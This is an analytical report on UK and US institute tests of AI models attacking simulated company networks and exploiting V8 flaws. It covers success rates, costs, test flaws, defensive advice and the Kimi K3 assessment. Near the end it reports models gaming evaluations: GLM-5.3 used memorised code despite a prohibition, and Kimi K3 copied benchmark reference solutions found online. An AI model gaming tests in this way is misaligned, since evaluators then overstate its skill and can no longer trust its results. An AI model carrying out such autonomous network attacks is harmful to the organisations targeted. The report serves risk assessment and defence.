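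Even in ten runs, one genuine finish proves that a model can complete the attack, and three make a fluke less likely. The exact success rate matters less to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the true rate were 11 per cent, the low end of the interval for three finishes in ten, an attacker would have about a 44 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. At a true rate of 30 per cent, the chance would be about 83 per cent.

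All these intervals measure only the random variation between runs on one test network. A total of 1,000 runs on The Last Ones would narrow them, but AISI would still not know how often the model would succeed on a different network.

### Ten million tokens or a hundred million

Whether any model finished The Last Ones depended on AISI's token limit. In July AISI reported that none of the models it had tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished between three and six runs in ten with 100 million tokens, but if AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, both would have finished none, like Opus 4.6.

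Extra tokens in a single run let a model explore more of the network, retry failed steps, recover from mistakes and attempt later steps it would otherwise never reach. One run of 100 million tokens gave the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint roughly an even chance or better of finishing this range, whereas ten separate runs of 10 million would all have failed to finish it.

The size of the gain depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it had reached steps it could not complete. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, but near the top of the range, where few steps remained. In AISI's April tests, the first checkpoint had still been improving at the limit.

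The threshold for "still improving" is a gain of one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget, which on this range is only about a third of a step out of 32. The label therefore shows that a model was still making progress, but not that a larger budget would have let it finish.

Comparing results at 10 million and 100 million tokens is also difficult for some older models. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. If those five runs were unusually good or bad, the average would shift at 10 million tokens for reasons unrelated to the budget. The ten full-length runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview do not have this problem.

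An attacker can easily increase the token budget, since doing so takes money and time but no hacking skill. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at developers' advertised prices. If cost is proportional to tokens, going from 10 million to 100 million adds less than $80.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would put a full run at about $425. At that price, a completed attack would cost about $1,400 on average if the model finished three runs in ten, and $700 if it finished six in ten. These estimates err on the high side because a model that finishes early does not use all its tokens. They are also uncertain, since the interval of 11 to 60 per cent for the first checkpoint's completion rate alone allows anything from about $700 to $3,900 per success.

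Cheaper models are not necessarily better value for an attacker, because a low price per run is little use if the model stalls at the same step each time. AISI estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. Price matters more among models that can finish. The security company XBOW, whose tests The Decoder also describes, found that an agent based on GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview at lower cost when given more time. XBOW tested how well the models found vulnerabilities, not whether they could carry out whole network attacks, so the same may not hold on the ranges.

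Token prices do not cover all of an attacker's costs. AISI gave the models access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain and might lose, along with the tokens, if the model were caught. However, AISI expects falling token prices to put large token budgets within reach of more people. A speculative attack that only a well-funded group would pay for in one year may be affordable for an individual soon after.

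### How far AISI's conclusion holds

In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not yet tested the model on a hardened network and so had no evidence that it failed on them.

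The term "weakly defended" may slightly overstate the test's defences. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and in May AISI described its ranges as simulating "undefended" networks. The result extends to a network with basic antivirus software or a part-time administrator only if those defences would not have stopped the model. That may be true, but The Last Ones could not test it.

Defenders would also make a model less likely to complete the whole chain. If they had a 2 per cent chance of spotting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, it would escape detection about 52 per cent of the time. A model that finishes 60 per cent of its runs on an undefended network would then finish about 31 per cent, or about 12 per cent if the chance of detection were 5 per cent per step. Retrying would also become risky, because each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice.

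The models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model may have searched the whole network noisily because that was the quickest way to finish, even if it could have been more careful. The runs are therefore not reliable evidence of how well Mythos Preview could hide. The limited other evidence pointed towards poor concealment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The NCSC published that view on 30 March 2026, about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *AgentCyberRange* likewise found that models left warning signs when they faced defences, although some altered their attacks to get past protections on individual machines.

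An alarm stops an attack only if somebody responds in time. A small organisation may have nobody watching at night, or no monitoring at all, so a test without defenders is more realistic for it than it sounds. AISI's conclusion is best supported for these networks and much less well supported for a company whose security team can isolate a machine within minutes.

The planted path could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. Experts had built a route through The Last Ones, so every obstacle on it had a solution that a persistent model would eventually find. A real network may have no complete route from the attacker's starting point to the target. It may also have several, created by years of forgotten accounts and unrepaired software, so an attacker who got stuck on one could try another. The range's small size also has mixed effects, because a network with thousands of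 machines takes longer to search but probably contains more mistakes.

AISI has some evidence that models can find attack routes nobody planted. It had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing environment, and one found a chain of five independent steps by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. The search cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought it was unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review.

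That finding weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because five steps in a cloud system are very different from 32 steps across an office network. To test the objection directly, AISI built a hardened range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network that had been through a security design review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

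## Zero Energy, a hardened test network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes nobody had planted. In April, AISI had been unable to say whether any model could attack a well-defended network. The Zero Energy results only partly answer that question, because a set-up mistake let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended and nobody was defending the network while they worked.

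### The network and the goal

Zero Energy simulates the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps helped build the network, as it had with The Last Ones, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies partly on other outlets, the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. If so, that is stronger evidence of difficulty than the fact that no route was planted, since designers can leave a way in by accident.

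According to Help Net Security, citing AISI's technical report, the network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. A forest is its outermost security boundary, so an administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another. An intruder who takes over the corporate computers still has to find a way into the research forest.

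Other controls make that harder. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, which keeps their login details off ordinary computers where an intruder might find them. Signing or encryption makes internal traffic harder to alter. Employees reach their services through single sign-on. Unlike The Last Ones, which had no defensive tools, Zero Energy has endpoint protection software that watches each machine for malicious activity and responds automatically.

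The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, connected to the network but without login details for it. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest. To prove they had it, they had to return the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that the system stores. AISI gave them this goal and no hints, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, and monitored their actions separately to keep them within the test. It also cut off internet access, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools.

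Zero Energy has no planned route, so there is no fixed list of steps to count, and the main result is the number of runs in which a model returned the right hash. A model could not realistically guess the hash, so a correct answer is good evidence of success, but a failed run does not show how close the model came.

### The results

| Model | Runs solved | 95 per cent interval | Median time | Median cost |
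|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News headlines mostly used that time, but the median run took nearly three times as long.

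GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but by the Wilson interval its true success rate on this range could be as low as about 76 per cent.

The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much better established than the gap between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If Sol had made only three attempts and were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, three failures among the 15 runs would all be Sol's by chance only once in 455 times. With more attempts by Sol, chance would be an even less likely explanation.

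The first time AISI used the new range, both Astra models solved every run they finished, so it was already too easy to compare them by success rate. But at the median, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor took about 2.8 times as long and cost about 2.6 times as much.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The institute had raised its forecasts throughout the year, as CursDeGuvernare notes, but the models still exceeded them. No publicly released model had finished even The Last Ones before April, five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

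GPT-6.2 Astra did not need an unusually large token budget. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones, a much easier network. If cost is proportional to tokens, the $50 run used roughly 22 million. In July, AISI had found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and could not have fit into four days one after another, so several must have overlapped. Similarly, an attacker could target many networks at once, which would require more money but not more skilled people.

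### Experiments where no route was known

On a range with planted flaws, a model can make a lot of progress by recognising a familiar weakness and exploiting it with a familiar tool. Many of those tools were of little use on Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, says the Astra models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired broken ones, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography.

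Attacking this network is closer to research than to following a procedure. A person solving a prepared puzzle knows that a solution exists, so a failed attempt means they should try something else. On a network that experts have tried to secure, a failed attempt may mean that the idea was wrong, that the experiment was badly designed, or that there is no way through at that point. The model has to decide which, and whether to use the next ten million tokens on the same idea or another.

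AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it thinks the Astra models may be better than their predecessors at solving problems on their own. The earlier ranges also gave models less reason to behave this way, because a model that can use a known flaw does not need to look for an unknown one. The change in test may therefore partly explain the new behaviour. Sol's failures suggest that the models differ too, since a hard network alone does not make a model capable of research.

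None of this means that the models found a zero-day in any run. Combining known weaknesses in a new way is also original work, but only a zero-day threatens every other user of the same software. AISI has publicly described how the models worked, but without the technical detail that an attacker could copy.

Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that each test one skill. On simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100 per cent and Sol 94 per cent. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent, which suggests that Astra improved more in this area. An evaluator who had seen only the network scores might have expected the two models to do about equally well on Zero Energy, but Astra solved every completed run there and Sol solved none.

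In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not successfully attack a "fully hardened" one, a limit that did not appear in the Zero Energy test. The two results are compatible because "hardened" has no standard meaning. AISI's network had strong controls but lacked some protections that a fully hardened system would have. It also gave an attacker many places to look for weaknesses, and a single well-secured target may have very few.

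AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". OpenAI defines this threshold partly as the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

The most serious flaw in the test was a misconfigured router. AISI had intended the models to break into machines on the edge of the network first and then work inwards. The error let them skip that step and reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, though they still had no passwords. AISI's checks had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

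The error makes the models look more capable of a complete intrusion than AISI has shown them to be. If they had got past the edge of the network only half the time, 12 solved runs would have become about six. They might also have got past it every time, taking a few more hours. AISI has not measured this. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a statement in which the institute described the starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation between its parts and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure the two stages separately.

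AISI wanted to know how the models would do against the network it had designed, but the errors made the actual network easier to attack. The test therefore didn't measure what AISI intended, even though real networks also contain such errors and attackers rely on mistakes that reviewers missed. The results still support a narrower but important conclusion, which is that both Astra models, given a position inside the network and no passwords, repeatedly took control of its most protected part.

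The models also had the advantage of facing no human defenders. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but the network had no security operations centre, the team that watches for alarms and responds to them, and no AI system doing that job. The test therefore shows that the models got past automated defences, but it did not measure how they would do against people.

An attack's duration matters far more when defenders are watching. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 5 per cent chance each hour of detecting and removing the intruder. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would finish without being stopped about 11 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 45 per cent for an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and about 76 per cent for one as long as that model's fastest run. On these assumptions, a faster model is much more dangerous even if it is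 no stealthier.

Some evidence suggests that the Astra generation is not stealthier. In Irregular's short evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, so the jump in attacking skill came with almost no improvement in hiding. However, that test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra and was not run on Zero Energy.

Two gaps in the machines' own protection made the range easier. One was the lack of virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that keeps secrets in an isolated part of memory where even an intruder who controls the machine can't easily read them. AISI turned it off because it did not work well with the way the computers were simulated. How much this helped the models depends on whether their routes relied on such secrets.

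The machines lacked any updates issued from September 2026 onwards, so they were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the summer, so a delay like that matters more than it used to. Installing every update promptly might have closed some of the routes, but many companies don't do this, so the old software is realistic for them.

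It is less clear whether other differences from real networks make the test easier or harder. The network runs entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside providers for cloud services, logins and security tools. Those providers may monitor for intruders better than the customer could, but they also add connections and accounts that an attacker can abuse. The network's small size also has mixed effects, as it did on The Last Ones. Zero Energy has no staff who might fall for a deceptive email and no forgotten old systems, so it lacks some of the easiest ways in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

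The goal was also narrow. A model succeeded once it returned the hash, but a criminal or a spy would still have to find and copy out the valuable files, or disrupt the company's work. Administrative control usually makes that last stage much easier, so omitting it probably overstates the models' abilities less than the absence of defenders does.

### In what sense the result is a floor

AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage that The Jakarta Post quotes. Because of the models' original research, AISI thinks they can do more than one test showed, and it did not try everything that might have improved the result. A better scaffold or a larger budget could have helped. So could a skilled person steering the agent away from hopeless ideas, which AISI did not measure. The lack of internet access also held the models back, whereas a real attacker could let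 a model read documentation and fetch tools.

Extra help could not have raised the success rate, which was already 12 out of 12, but it could have made the runs faster and cheaper or enabled the models to solve a harder network. In this sense, the result is a lower bound on what these models can do from inside a network of this kind, without safeguards or opposition.

The models might do less well against a real company than they did on Zero Energy. The router error, the missing security team, the disabled protection and the old software could each have made success more likely than it would be against a well-run organisation. AISI notes that a real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or outrun the network's defenders. Mathur doubts that these barriers would meaningfully stop an attack, but the test provides no evidence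 on this because it removed all of them.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. These safeguards may affect how many people could misuse the model, but they do not change what the test measured.

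### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own interpretation the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports that he thinks the newest models could attack some UK company networks, and that these attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

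Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to reconsider risks they had decided to accept. For example, a company might have left an old server running because only a skilled attacker with weeks to spare could have exploited it. If that work now costs a few hundred dollars and takes a day or two, the company's reasoning no longer holds.

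Much of his practical advice concerns the two things that Zero Energy did not test, getting in and avoiding detection:

- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and put the rest behind identity checks or a corporate virtual private network.
- Keep a record of what remains exposed and who is responsible for it.
- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, and replace or take offline any exposed system that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control it.
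- Monitor continuously for signs of intrusion, and be ready to isolate and restore systems while critical services keep running.
- Use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an incident.

This emphasis fits the test result. Zero Energy already had a dedicated workstation for administrators, separate forests and automatic protection, and the Astra models still took control of it from inside. Good internal design therefore also needs someone to respond when it starts to fail. Internal design still helps, since the same network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, and each obstacle gives defenders more time to notice an intruder.

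Help Net Security observes that the advice largely matches what the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others already recommend against automated attacks. It is difficult to carry out, because an organisation that takes weeks to approve an update needs more than advice to do it in hours. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, had also argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon concluded attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace.

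AISI shared the findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before they became public and before he spoke on AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber. He said that day that the world had reached a "tipping point" with the technology and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

### Attacks on real organisations

Real attacks provide a check on laboratory results because they involve defenders, untidy networks, safeguards and the risk of arrest, which the tests leave out. In the best-known early case, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against around thirty organisations at once. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. AI agents carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. People did the rest, so the case falls short of the autonomous capability that AISI tests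 for, but it shows that attackers were already delegating most of the work to AI more than a year before the Zero Energy results.

On 22 September 2026 Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record pace of software fixes. By November Britain's NCSC was reporting a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan an attack, operate ordinary hacking tools and adjust its next attempt based on the results. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that developers originally designed these frameworks for authorised security testing. The attackers ran them with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

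Some of these attacks interrupted services and others compromised systems, but they did not involve original research of the kind AISI saw on Zero Energy. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks.

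The most prominent case was an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the British benefits system. On 27 November the department announced disruption to its online services. Three days later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding, and that the government had not identified the attackers or the tools. Benefit payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence so far of lost customer data. No public information connects the attack with either Astra model, and the timing alone, four days before AISI published, does not show a link.

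The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In the same figures, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, the misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote-access service. All four are forms of initial access, the stage that the router error let the Astra models skip.

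Even the strongest models have mostly used simple methods to reach real systems. Martin reports that models from four American developers reached such systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar argument about attackers in a November speech, which The Straits Times previewed in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, caused by old, tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale.

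These cases confirm AISI's finding that models can do much of an attacker's work cheaply and persistently, and show that this holds outside a laboratory. They neither confirm nor contradict its finding that a model can devise its own way through a hardened network. Attackers who can get into a hundred neglected networks have little reason to spend $168 on a well-kept one, and any who wanted to use the Astra models would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. The record is also likely to be incomplete, because investigators reconstruct an intrusion from the traces it leaves, and those traces may not show whether a person or a model chose each step.

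The comparison will be more informative once attackers can run models this capable on their own computers. Haigh expects that to happen during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight releases trail the most capable models by four to six months.

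## Kimi K3, an open-weight model assessed before its weights were released

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the model's parameters, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability before that date, and NIST published their joint assessment on 23 July. They found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest American models, although it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

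### Eleven days before the weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. People can copy the model to private machines that nobody monitors, and can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

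Publishing weights also has benefits. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and rely on a version that nobody else can change. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights.

The institutes published their findings a week after the model came out, four days before its weights were due to be released. Neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait. Before weights are released, a government can give the developer reasons to delay or change the release, and it can warn defenders about the capabilities attackers will soon have. It may also learn that the model is weaker than people feared.

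Two later releases show what a developer can do before publishing a model's weights. Z.ai, another Beijing company, announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay. In October Moonshot said that it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Reducing a model's skill may last longer than training it to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has a less capable model, though further training might restore the skill.

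The window also limits what testers can do. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Testing is easier once the weights are public, because evaluators can run the model on their own computers, but by then the results can no longer influence the release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, and its report is dated 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model on 16 June.

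### How ExploitBench measures an exploit

Much of the evidence on Kimi K3 comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a difficult target because billions of devices use it and Google has added several layers of protection. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete exploit for any of these flaws.

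The model receives a flawed version of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. This puts it in the position of an attacker who studies a published fix and targets people who have not yet installed it, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can find a zero-day. In each attempt, the model has up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than money or time so that expensive models and slow servers are not at a disadvantage.

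Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success, but crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. ExploitBench therefore records 16 milestones in five stages. For each of three models from the original study, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model.

| Stage | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
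|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control inside V8's protected memory | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Gain some control outside it | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The last stage, arbitrary code execution, usually matters most to an attacker. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model in the study to achieve it, and did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard scaffold.

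The grading is automatic and doesn't rely on another model's judgement, so a model can't earn credit by claiming success. For the later stages, an exploit has to read or change random values correctly in three separate rounds, and the grader sets new values each time. But the benchmark leaves out much of a real attack, because it does not test whether an exploit escapes detection or works on machines whose exact software the attacker doesn't know.

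### What the institutes found

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

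CAISI calculates the score as the share of milestones a model reaches. The first two stages contain five of the 16 milestones, so a model that reached and triggered every flaw but never gained any control would score about 31 per cent. Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent is therefore not the share of exploits it completed. It probably missed some early milestones and reached some later ones, because certain V8 flaws rarely cause a crash.

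Kimi K3's true success rate on flaws of this kind could be as high as about 9 per cent, based on the Wilson interval. That is still far below the 49 per cent the leading models achieved.

The comparison with the American models needs some care because the institutes do not name them. Those models averaged 76.2 per cent, well above the 57.2 per cent that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier the same month. The American models may have been newer, or the set-up may have changed. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 to about 24 per cent between the two reports, so the set-up or scoring probably changed a little. A change that small could not explain the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

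On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished one of ten runs. If that run counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15.

The most capable models had finished six and seven runs in ten, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as that between one and seven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly less reliable than the best model. Its finishing rate is much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 40 per cent.

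The institutes nonetheless concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic had restricted that model to selected partners, whereas anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3. Someone with a private copy can also keep trying without a developer noticing, which makes a low success rate less of an obstacle.

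Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. On a harder set of tasks that required vulnerability research, the model made progress but produced no verified solutions.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the range. For the American models, the institutes had switched off system-level safeguards, such as filters that check requests, which the public versions keep. The American scores therefore show what those models can do for someone who has special access or has got past the filters, while Kimi K3's show what any user could try. For an ordinary attacker, the practical difference between the models is smaller than 76 against 32 per cent suggests.

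### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI also combines each model's results from different benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Raw marks are not comparable when some students take an easy exam and others a hard one, so the method jointly estimates how difficult each question is and how able each student is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

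The scale measures odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a model has ability A and a task has difficulty D, both in points, its chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

When A equals D, the chance of success is 50 per cent and the odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, or a chance of about 91 per cent. The tenfold increase is in the odds, not the probability. On a task that the weaker model completes 10 per cent of the time, the stronger one would complete it about 53 per cent of the time.

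CAISI (2026) used the scale in its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Across five fields, including cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task are about 14 times higher, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro completes a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it about 93 per cent of the time.

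Kimi K3's place on the cyber version of the scale was more uncertain than other models' because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. Luck has a large effect when there are few tasks. Suppose a model took 41 pass-or-fail tasks and had a 50 per cent chance on each. The 95 per cent interval around its ability would extend about 106 points either way, so its true odds of success could be nearly double the estimate or little more than half of it. With 400 such tasks, the interval would shrink to about 34 points either way. ExploitBench's milestones provide more information than a pass or fail, but they are not independent, because a model must trigger a flaw before it can exploit it.

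Relying on one benchmark also creates a problem that the interval may not capture. The scale gives each model a single level of ability, as if a model good at one kind of hacking were equally good at the others. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and the comparison models show that this is only roughly true.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
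| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's selection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. An evaluator who knew only Kimi K3's ExploitBench score could therefore be badly wrong about its other skills. The institutes had some evidence about those skills from The Last Ones but did not include it in the estimate.

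DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32 per cent is less certain than the others in the table because CAISI ran only some of the challenges on it and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. This helps when testers are short of time, but it makes the score depend on the statistical model of ability as well as on how the AI system performed.

### Leaked answers, shortcuts and refusals

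Narrow intervals do not help if the tasks fail to measure the intended skill. The answers to public benchmarks may appear in a model's training data, and developers can choose to publish the benchmarks on which their model does best. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs on a par with American models about two months older. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public. It found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

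Memory can have a large effect on test results, as it did when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately introduced into open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), recalled code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered, which it could not do with unfamiliar software. Cutting off internet access does not solve this problem, and the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it.

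ExploitBench also uses public flaws, some of which researchers have explained in detail online. Lee and Brumley's random values offer some protection against copying, because an exploit with fixed memory addresses taken from a website will fail. None of the 429 submissions they found with fixed addresses earned credit. But a model could still have memorised the general approach, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled this out.

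Agents can also take shortcuts during a test, a problem CAISI discusses in its research post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Soon after Kimi K3's release, the American research firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills when it looked up the benchmark's reference solutions online and used them, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. A score based only on correct answers would have counted this as skill.

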